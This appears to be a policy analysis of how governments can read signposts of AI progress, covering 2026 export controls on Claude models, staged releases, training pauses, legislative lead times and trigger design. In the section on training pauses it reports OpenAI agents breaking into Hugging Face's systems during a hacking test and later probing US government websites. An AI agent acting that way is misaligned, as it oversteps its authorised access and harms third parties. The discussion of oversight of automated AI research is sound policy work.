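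On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its remaining partners, including all the foreign ones.

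The legal basis for the outage should worry importing states more than its length. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. It had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner. An American customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department explicit authority over remote access. Importing states can follow both the lawsuit and the bill, either of which could change their position months before another cut-off.

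American customers lost Fable 5 too, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, the government could exclude foreigners while American companies keep their access, and it would face much less pressure to relent. Better identity checks at American developers are therefore a useful warning sign, though companies also have other good reasons to introduce them.

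The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who called the suspension "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States wouldn't use this leverage. Cohere competes with the big American developers, so he stood to gain from the alarm. Critics cited in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) argued that the suspension also gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time to catch up.

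### Releases in stages

OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported that on 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. An executive order signed that month lets developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The arrangement is nominally voluntary, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later, and the model eventually reached paying users.

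GPT-6 Astra spread faster, in stages that depended on what customers paid rather than on their nationality. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI was giving it first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak access programme. A day later, the model began reaching business customers and subscribers to the most expensive individual plans, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* reported that subscribers paying $20 a month began to get it within days, with tight limits. According to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, developers could pay to use the model directly, but OpenAI excluded users of the free and cheapest plans.

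Cyber work was the exception. OpenAI judged that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) limits the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and says other defenders will get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A foreign ministry with a business subscription can use Astra to draft documents but not to search its own networks for the most serious weaknesses.

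| Model or function | Who went without | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone | 19 days | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic switched it off for all |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Everyone, then all but approved US organisations | 14 days for the approved group, longer for foreign partners | Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 | All but vetted partners | Probably a few weeks | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
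| GPT-6 Astra, general use | Most customers | One day to about a week for most paying users | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber work | All but a small group of testers | No end date at launch | OpenAI |

Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today. A restricted launch can result from safety testing, a shortage of chips or a request from the US government. An importing state should find out the reason before it treats the launch as evidence that foreigners are losing access.

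The best single measure for that state is how long its own customers wait for a model after American customers get it. For Fable 5 the wait was zero, since everyone lost and regained access at the same time. For Mythos 5 it was at least four days and still growing on 30 June. Most of the headlines were about Fable 5, so this difference would have been easy to miss.

Governments also differ in how much say they have before a model is released. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Europe has no pre-release check. A European government that wants to know whether a delay is really for safety must rely mostly on the word of an American company or agency.

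### Lasting exclusion in a slow world

A brief delay sets an importing state back very little. If the frontier gains 15 points a year on the ECI, customers who wait 19 days miss about 0.8 points of progress, and those who wait out a 30-day review miss about 1.2. They may also get a safer model as a result.

Lasting exclusion does harm even if AI stops improving, because adoption requires investment that takes years to pay off. A hospital might spend $10 million reorganising its work around a closed foreign model, then save $4 million a year for five years. The table assumes that the model never improves and that the hospital saves nothing from the year it permanently loses access.

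| Access over the five years | Expected savings |
|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | $20 million |
| 19 days lost every year | $19 million |
| 10% chance each year of permanent loss | $14.7 million |
| 40% chance each year of permanent loss | $5.5 million |

An annual outage as long as Fable 5's hardly affects the decision. Once the yearly chance of permanently losing access exceeds about 22 percent, the hospital would expect to lose money by reorganising and shouldn't do it at all. Its managers will act on their own estimate of that chance, so a credible threat of exclusion can slow adoption before anyone loses access. The gains in a slow world come mainly from reorganisation, so such a threat can reduce the strategy's main expected benefit.

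Open-weight models limit the damage, since they may do the hospital's work nearly as well if the frontier is moving slowly. The hospital still has to pay to switch, and it depends on somebody continuing to publish good weights. If the best suppliers permanently exclude a country, its government has more reason to protect adoption by funding a middle power's version of frontier-first, even if the frontier is moving slowly.

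Exclusion from the newest cyber functions can matter sooner than exclusion from general use, because defenders who never get the closed model lose the whole adaptation buffer. The government should therefore judge cyber access separately and accept less delay in getting it.

### Pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

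A pause by the leader can make a rival appear to be racing. Suppose the leaders and a follower all gain 15 points a year, the follower is four months (5 points) behind, and every leading developer then stops for a month. The gap falls to 3.75 points by the end of the pause. The lag stays at four months while the follower is still matching scores that the leaders reached before they stopped. It drops to three months when the follower passes the level at which they paused, four months after the pause began. An analyst who had forgotten the pause by then could easily mistake this drop for a burst of effort by the follower. The effect in 2026 was probably smaller, since OpenAI's competitors continued to train models.

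A true pause does not harm importing states, because it delays new models for customers in every country alike. But if a developer withholds a finished model and keeps using it for its own research, its lead over everyone outside grows. Customers see no new model in either case. OpenAI's September pause restricted internal work as well, since it covered testing and tool use with its most capable models, according to its announcement. An importing state negotiating for access could ask a developer to disclose whether it is still using any model it has withheld.

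Pauses also affect how Beijing and Washington judge each other. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue, which makes its pause a more credible sign of restraint than a speech would have been. Outsiders would find a Chinese pause much harder to recognise, because a developer that published nothing for three months might have stopped for safety, run short of chips (as Z.ai reportedly did), or decided to withhold its best model.

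## Whether warnings arrive before policy can act

The US government barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, but governments rarely move that fast. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, and some of the rules will not apply until August 2028. Whether a signpost gives enough warning depends on how fast the government can act as well as on the indicator, and past decisions show what speeds are realistic.

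### How long governments take

| Measure | From public proposal to decision | From decision to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No public proposal | Same day |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | No public proposal | 2 weeks, then over 2 years to close gaps |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | No public proposal | 4 months planned, but it never took effect |
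| Pentagon committee on advanced AI | 5 months | 13 months to its first report |
| EU AI Act | 39 months | 6 to 48 months |
| Large data centre | Varies | 2 to 3 years |
| High-voltage power line | Varies | 4 to 8 years |

The construction times come from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), and the one for power lines applies to advanced economies.

An export control can take effect within weeks and still take years to achieve its purpose. The US Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and all of them were in force two weeks later. They restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links and were therefore legal to sell. The department took a year to close that gap, and it did not restrict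 the fast memory in AI chips until December 2024.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups, limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy, and put the weights of the most capable closed models under export controls for the first time. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, only four months after it was issued, which is less time than analysts would have needed to tell whether AI progress was speeding up.

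The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and when ChatGPT came out 19 months later, legislators had to write them during the negotiations. The act entered into force in August 2024. Duties on developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year after that. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The last of these rules will take effect more than seven years after the proposal.

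The US Congress can be faster when it attaches a measure to a bill that has to pass. Senator Mike Rounds proposed a Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence on 31 July 2025, and Congress ordered a similar one that December in Section 1535 of the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), the annual defence authorisation act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describe that act as one of the few "must-pass" bills each year. A proposal that is ready by summer can therefore become law by winter, but one that misses the bill may wait another year. Even then, the committee's public report is not due until 31 January 2027, 18 months after Rounds's proposal. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in that time.

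Newer AI legislation has long delays built in. Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers this delay the bill's biggest problem.

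Data centre construction can go faster than the usual figures suggest. xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, its Memphis data centre, in 122 days in 2024. It moved into an empty factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. A government can't plan on repeating this across an industry, because suitable buildings are scarce and turbine makers have long waiting lists.

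### Deciding in advance

A government that agrees on its response before a signpost reading arrives saves the time it would have spent deciding, but it still needs time to carry the response out. Deciding in advance therefore helps most with rules and least with construction, where building takes up most of the time.

In the earlier example of a fast world that allowed two years, noisy measurements made new security rules three months late. If ministers have already decided, they save six months and the rules arrive in time, after 21 months. The three-year power supply would still arrive after 54 months, so a government that wants it in a fast world has to start before the evidence is available.

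Starting early is less risky when the government can reverse its decision. If progress turns out to be slow, ministers can relax security rules, and data centres built for training can serve ordinary users, although they may be in the wrong places. Laws can be reversed in principle, but the EU needed eight months from the Commission's proposal just to postpone parts of the AI Act. The most dangerous measures are those a government can take within days of misreading a signpost and can't undo, such as approving a large sale of chips to a rival or the publication of a model's weights.

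A state could misread a warning. Three times since the start of 2025, many people concluded from a single event that the pace of AI or the ease of catching up had changed.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. In a paper published the month before, the company had estimated that training V3, the base model for R1, cost $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

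Many people concluded that followers could match the best American models within months. DeepSeek's R1 was good evidence for this, and later data support it. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models has stayed at three or four months.

Many concluded from R1 that matching the leading American models cost almost nothing, so chips and export controls hardly mattered. R1 was poor evidence for that, and the reasons were clear at the time. DeepSeek had disclosed in its own paper that the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had legally sold to China before the Commerce Department closed the gap in its rules. V3 therefore showed what a Chinese company could do with chips that the first controls had failed to stop. Amodei argued the same month that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing decline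 in training costs. He was also calling for tighter controls, which would help his company, but his argument has held up. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after trouble training it on Huawei chips.

Most measures governments took directly against DeepSeek were narrow and easy to reverse. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices. The United States tightened chip controls in April by requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, then loosened them by withdrawing the Diffusion Rule in May and promising in July to approve H20 sales. It's hard to attribute any of these decisions to R1 because trade negotiations and industry lobbying were also putting pressure on chip policy.

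If a government had estimated separately how soon a follower could catch up and how much computing power the follower would need, it would have changed the first estimate a good deal and the second only a little. It would then have had reason to spend more on cyber defence, but no strong reason to give up chip controls.

### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong, because the leading models were clustering at similar levels and none was pulling away. On 19 August Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over superhuman AI. They wrote that nobody knew how soon it would come, and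 that the United States risked falling behind China, which was more interested in using existing tools. Webster's case for running a marathon appeared the same month, and Ding's paper for RAND followed in September.

*We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025), a column published the same week as Schmidt and Xu's essay, treated Schmidt's change of emphasis as one of several signs that AI was becoming a normal industry. Another was that Leopold Aschenbrenner, famous for warning that AGI might arrive by 2027, was running a $1.5 billion AI hedge fund. But someone who still believed in rapid progress would also have good reason to run such a fund, and Aschenbrenner's had made 47 percent in the first half of the year.

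The measurements available that August did not show a slowdown. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, released 16 weeks earlier. That implies a doubling time of about six months, close to the average since 2019 but longer than the doubling time since 2024. METR's enlarged task suite later gave 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 2 hours for o3, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months. Two models with such wide uncertainty intervals can't establish a rate. A careful analyst would have concluded that GPT-5 was near the trend and barely changed the probability they gave to fast AI progress.

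The disappointment probably had more to do with how often OpenAI released models. o1 and o3 had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so most users compared GPT-5 with a model a few months old. GPT-5's horizon was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. Sacks's observation about clustering was also evidence of how easy it is to catch up, not of how fast AI is progressing.

American policy had turned towards adoption and exports before GPT-5 came out. In July 2025 the White House published an action plan and an order to promote sales of complete American AI systems abroad, so the later talk of a slowdown only added an argument for an existing policy. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nobody has shown that GPT-5's reception influenced him. If it did, he took an irreversible step on very weak evidence.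 The practical effect may have been small, since Nvidia was still forecasting no Chinese data-centre revenue in August 2026.

Congress hedged in the same month. The defence act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, and according to Basumallik and colleagues, many of them aimed to speed up adoption. The act also directed the Pentagon to prepare for artificial general intelligence.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled from about October 2025, two months after the supposed slowdown. Nobody could have predicted this from GPT-5, a different company's model. But a state that had wound down its frontier programme because of GPT-5 would have done so just as a leading developer was speeding up.

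### METR's study of Anthropic, November 2026

METR's evidence of 5 November 2026 was better than any in the two earlier cases, but the public could see less of it because Anthropic had redacted parts.

Reactions differed mainly in how far people extrapolated. thezvi wrote that the doubling had come several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, called the report perhaps the scariest she has read on AI and wrote that it changed the minds of some experts who had expected such a speedup later. The most alarming extrapolations assume that the speedup is compounding, which METR has not yet measured.

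Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had planned to take specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything happening inside its own AI development by the time its AI made two years of progress in one. The US government's closest equivalents arose from events in the autumn. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls on 29 September, and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Indian Express notes that Trump had disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

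By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one that directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI make companies set and stick to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

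Even on optimistic assumptions, most of the SAFE AI Act would come too late for a world like the one in the example, which allowed 24 months after the pace changed. If the pace changed in October 2025 and Congress passes the draft in January 2027, emergency orders would become available about 15 months after the change. Most of the other measures would arrive in July 2028, 33 months after it.

A month is too short to tell how well the November reading will hold up. Comparable studies at other developers would help, as would a second study at Anthropic showing whether the multiplier has risen above two. The three cases suggest that governments will keep facing a trade-off between speed and reliability. In 2025 people formed firm opinions within days from a single model, and those opinions were partly or mostly wrong, while the more careful finding took 13 months.

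### Who reads the signposts for governments

Government testing institutes, such as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, can measure some signposts without relying on developers' figures. By testing models themselves, they can track the lag between open-weight and closed models and the growth of dangerous skills. Testing a finished model shows little about how quickly its developer is building the next one. When the institutes get access also matters. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that developers use their strongest models internally before release, so rules that apply only at public deployment miss the risks of automated research.

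Sullivan and Feldman assign the tracking of signposts to the intelligence agencies, which are well placed to follow chips, power contracts and engineers in China. But US law greatly restricts spying on Americans, so the agencies would struggle to follow Anthropic or OpenAI, and could end up knowing more about research in China, the follower, than in the US, the leader. The National Security Agency also has a protective role, because the defence act requires its AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare.

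The Super Intelligence Force combines intelligence and policy work. Trump announced it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes him as saying its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." Officials responsible for keeping a lead may be slow to report that it is shrinking, or that the leading companies ought to slow down, so a government would get more candid assessments from a separate office.

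The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee has the broadest official mandate to look ahead. The Defense Secretary had to establish it by 1 April 2026, with the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. It must meet at least every three months, and its other members include the armed services' second-in-command officers and the officials in charge of buying, research, intelligence and the budget. Congress told the committee to analyse AI's likely path towards artificial general intelligence, including the infrastructure needed, and to assess whether adversaries are pursuing such intelligence. The committee must also write a strategy for adopting advanced AI, with "measurable goals" to guide spending.

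Those goals could include signposts, but the law doesn't require thresholds at which the Pentagon would change its plans. It also gives the committee no power to demand records from AI companies, so the committee has to rely on public data, intelligence and what developers choose to share. Its authority ends on 31 December 2027, about when Todd thinks Anthropic's internal research could plausibly be close to fully automated.

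Embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer with access like an employee's, could fill the largest gap. Amodei proposed them in September, naming METR as a suitable organisation, and Altman supported the idea. McCandlish describes METR's completed study as separate from that commitment. A permanent evaluator could collect the same measurements every month, which would make it much easier to date a change of pace. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides who comes in and what they may publish. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead embed government staff to test models before companies deploy them, even internally.

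### Fixed triggers and judgment

Governments already have some policies that start automatically when a statistic crosses a threshold, without a legislature having to reconvene. In the United States, extended unemployment benefits begin in a state when its insured unemployment rate reaches 5 percent and is at least 20 percent above the average for the same period in the previous two years. This works partly because the definition rarely changes and no single employer can change the figure much.

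AI thresholds go out of date much faster. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties such as assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents. Legislators agreed on that threshold in December 2023, when GPT-4 was among the few models likely to exceed it. By January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, though it was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just over half the threshold. The act combines a fixed rule with judgment by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it. Without those powers, the rule would have missed models much more capable than the ones that inspired it.

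Companies also design around published thresholds, as Nvidia did with the A800. For AI research, a threshold is hard to choose. Bodkin and colleagues argue that metrics like those of Chan and colleagues leave open what value would indicate too much risk. They cite Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom rated automated AI research a serious or primary risk. Respondents nevertheless doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line for it. One objected that a more concrete line would have less to do with the intelligence explosion people fear.

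Bodkin and colleagues also write that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Rodriguez describes an Anthropic threshold of two years' progress in one year, but this is compatible with their claim because the threshold calls for better security and monitoring and does not limit development.

Their alternative is a trigger based on human understanding. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would pause work on that piece, and on any release that depended on it, until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole team's right to release. The test would be hard to pass by adjusting a benchmark. It measures whether people are still in control, but it is a poor measure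 of pace, because a company whose staff understood everything could still be accelerating quickly.

Companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate the figures. A developer close to a safety threshold benefits from looking slow. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion on automated research, and it later found that the public August report understated Anthropic's acceleration. Developers also want to look fast when they are seeking investors, and KSL reports that Anthropic was preparing in November for what could be the largest share offering ever. These pressures might partly cancel out, but a government cannot know by how much.

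OpenAI has offered a new indicator of its own. In November, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*, it published the trend in its models' perplexity during pretraining, the first stage of training, and proposed using it to pace the industry. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is precise, takes little compute to measure, and is available long before a model's release. But it depends on the text a company picks and how it splits that text into tokens, so two companies' figures are comparable only if an outsider fixes both. It also misses most of what reinforcement learning adds later, so a pacing rule based on perplexity alone would encourage developers to move their effort into later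 training.

Rivals could exploit a published trigger. If Beijing knew that Washington would relax chip controls once China's lag passed twelve months, it could tell its companies to stop publishing weights to make that lag look longer. It could also exaggerate its progress to get Washington to waste money on a crash programme. A government can protect itself by telling its legislature the exact threshold in confidence and by basing the trigger on tests that its own institute runs.

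Leaving everything to judgment can also delay decisions, because officials facing a new technology often wait for it to settle down. Bodkin and colleagues note that US bank regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of their revised 2026 guidance on managing the risks of financial models because the technologies were "novel and rapidly evolving." Waiting may be sensible for guidance on credit models, but in a national AI strategy it would postpone the decision for as long as AI kept changing quickly, which is when the decision matters most.

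The choice between a fixed trigger and judgment can differ from one action to the next. Let *p* be the probability of a fast world once the trigger has fired, *d* the loss from waiting for ministers to review the evidence if the world is fast, *a* the loss from acting wrongly if it is slow, and *c* the share of false alarms a review would catch. Acting automatically is better when:

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *a*

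Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.6, *d* is 20 and *c* is 0.75. If new security rules have an *a* of 10, the two sides are 12 and 3, so the rules should take effect without a review. If cancelling a weapons programme to pay for computing power has an *a* of 100, the two sides are 12 and 30, so ministers should look at the evidence first.

A trigger can still be useful for the second kind of action if it forces a decision by a fixed date. Ministers could have 30 days after it fires to either act or explain publicly why they won't, with the outside evaluators' reading published alongside their reasons. Automatic measures should lapse after perhaps six months unless ministers renew them, so that a faulty index or a company's flattering figures would lead to six months of unneeded extra security at most.
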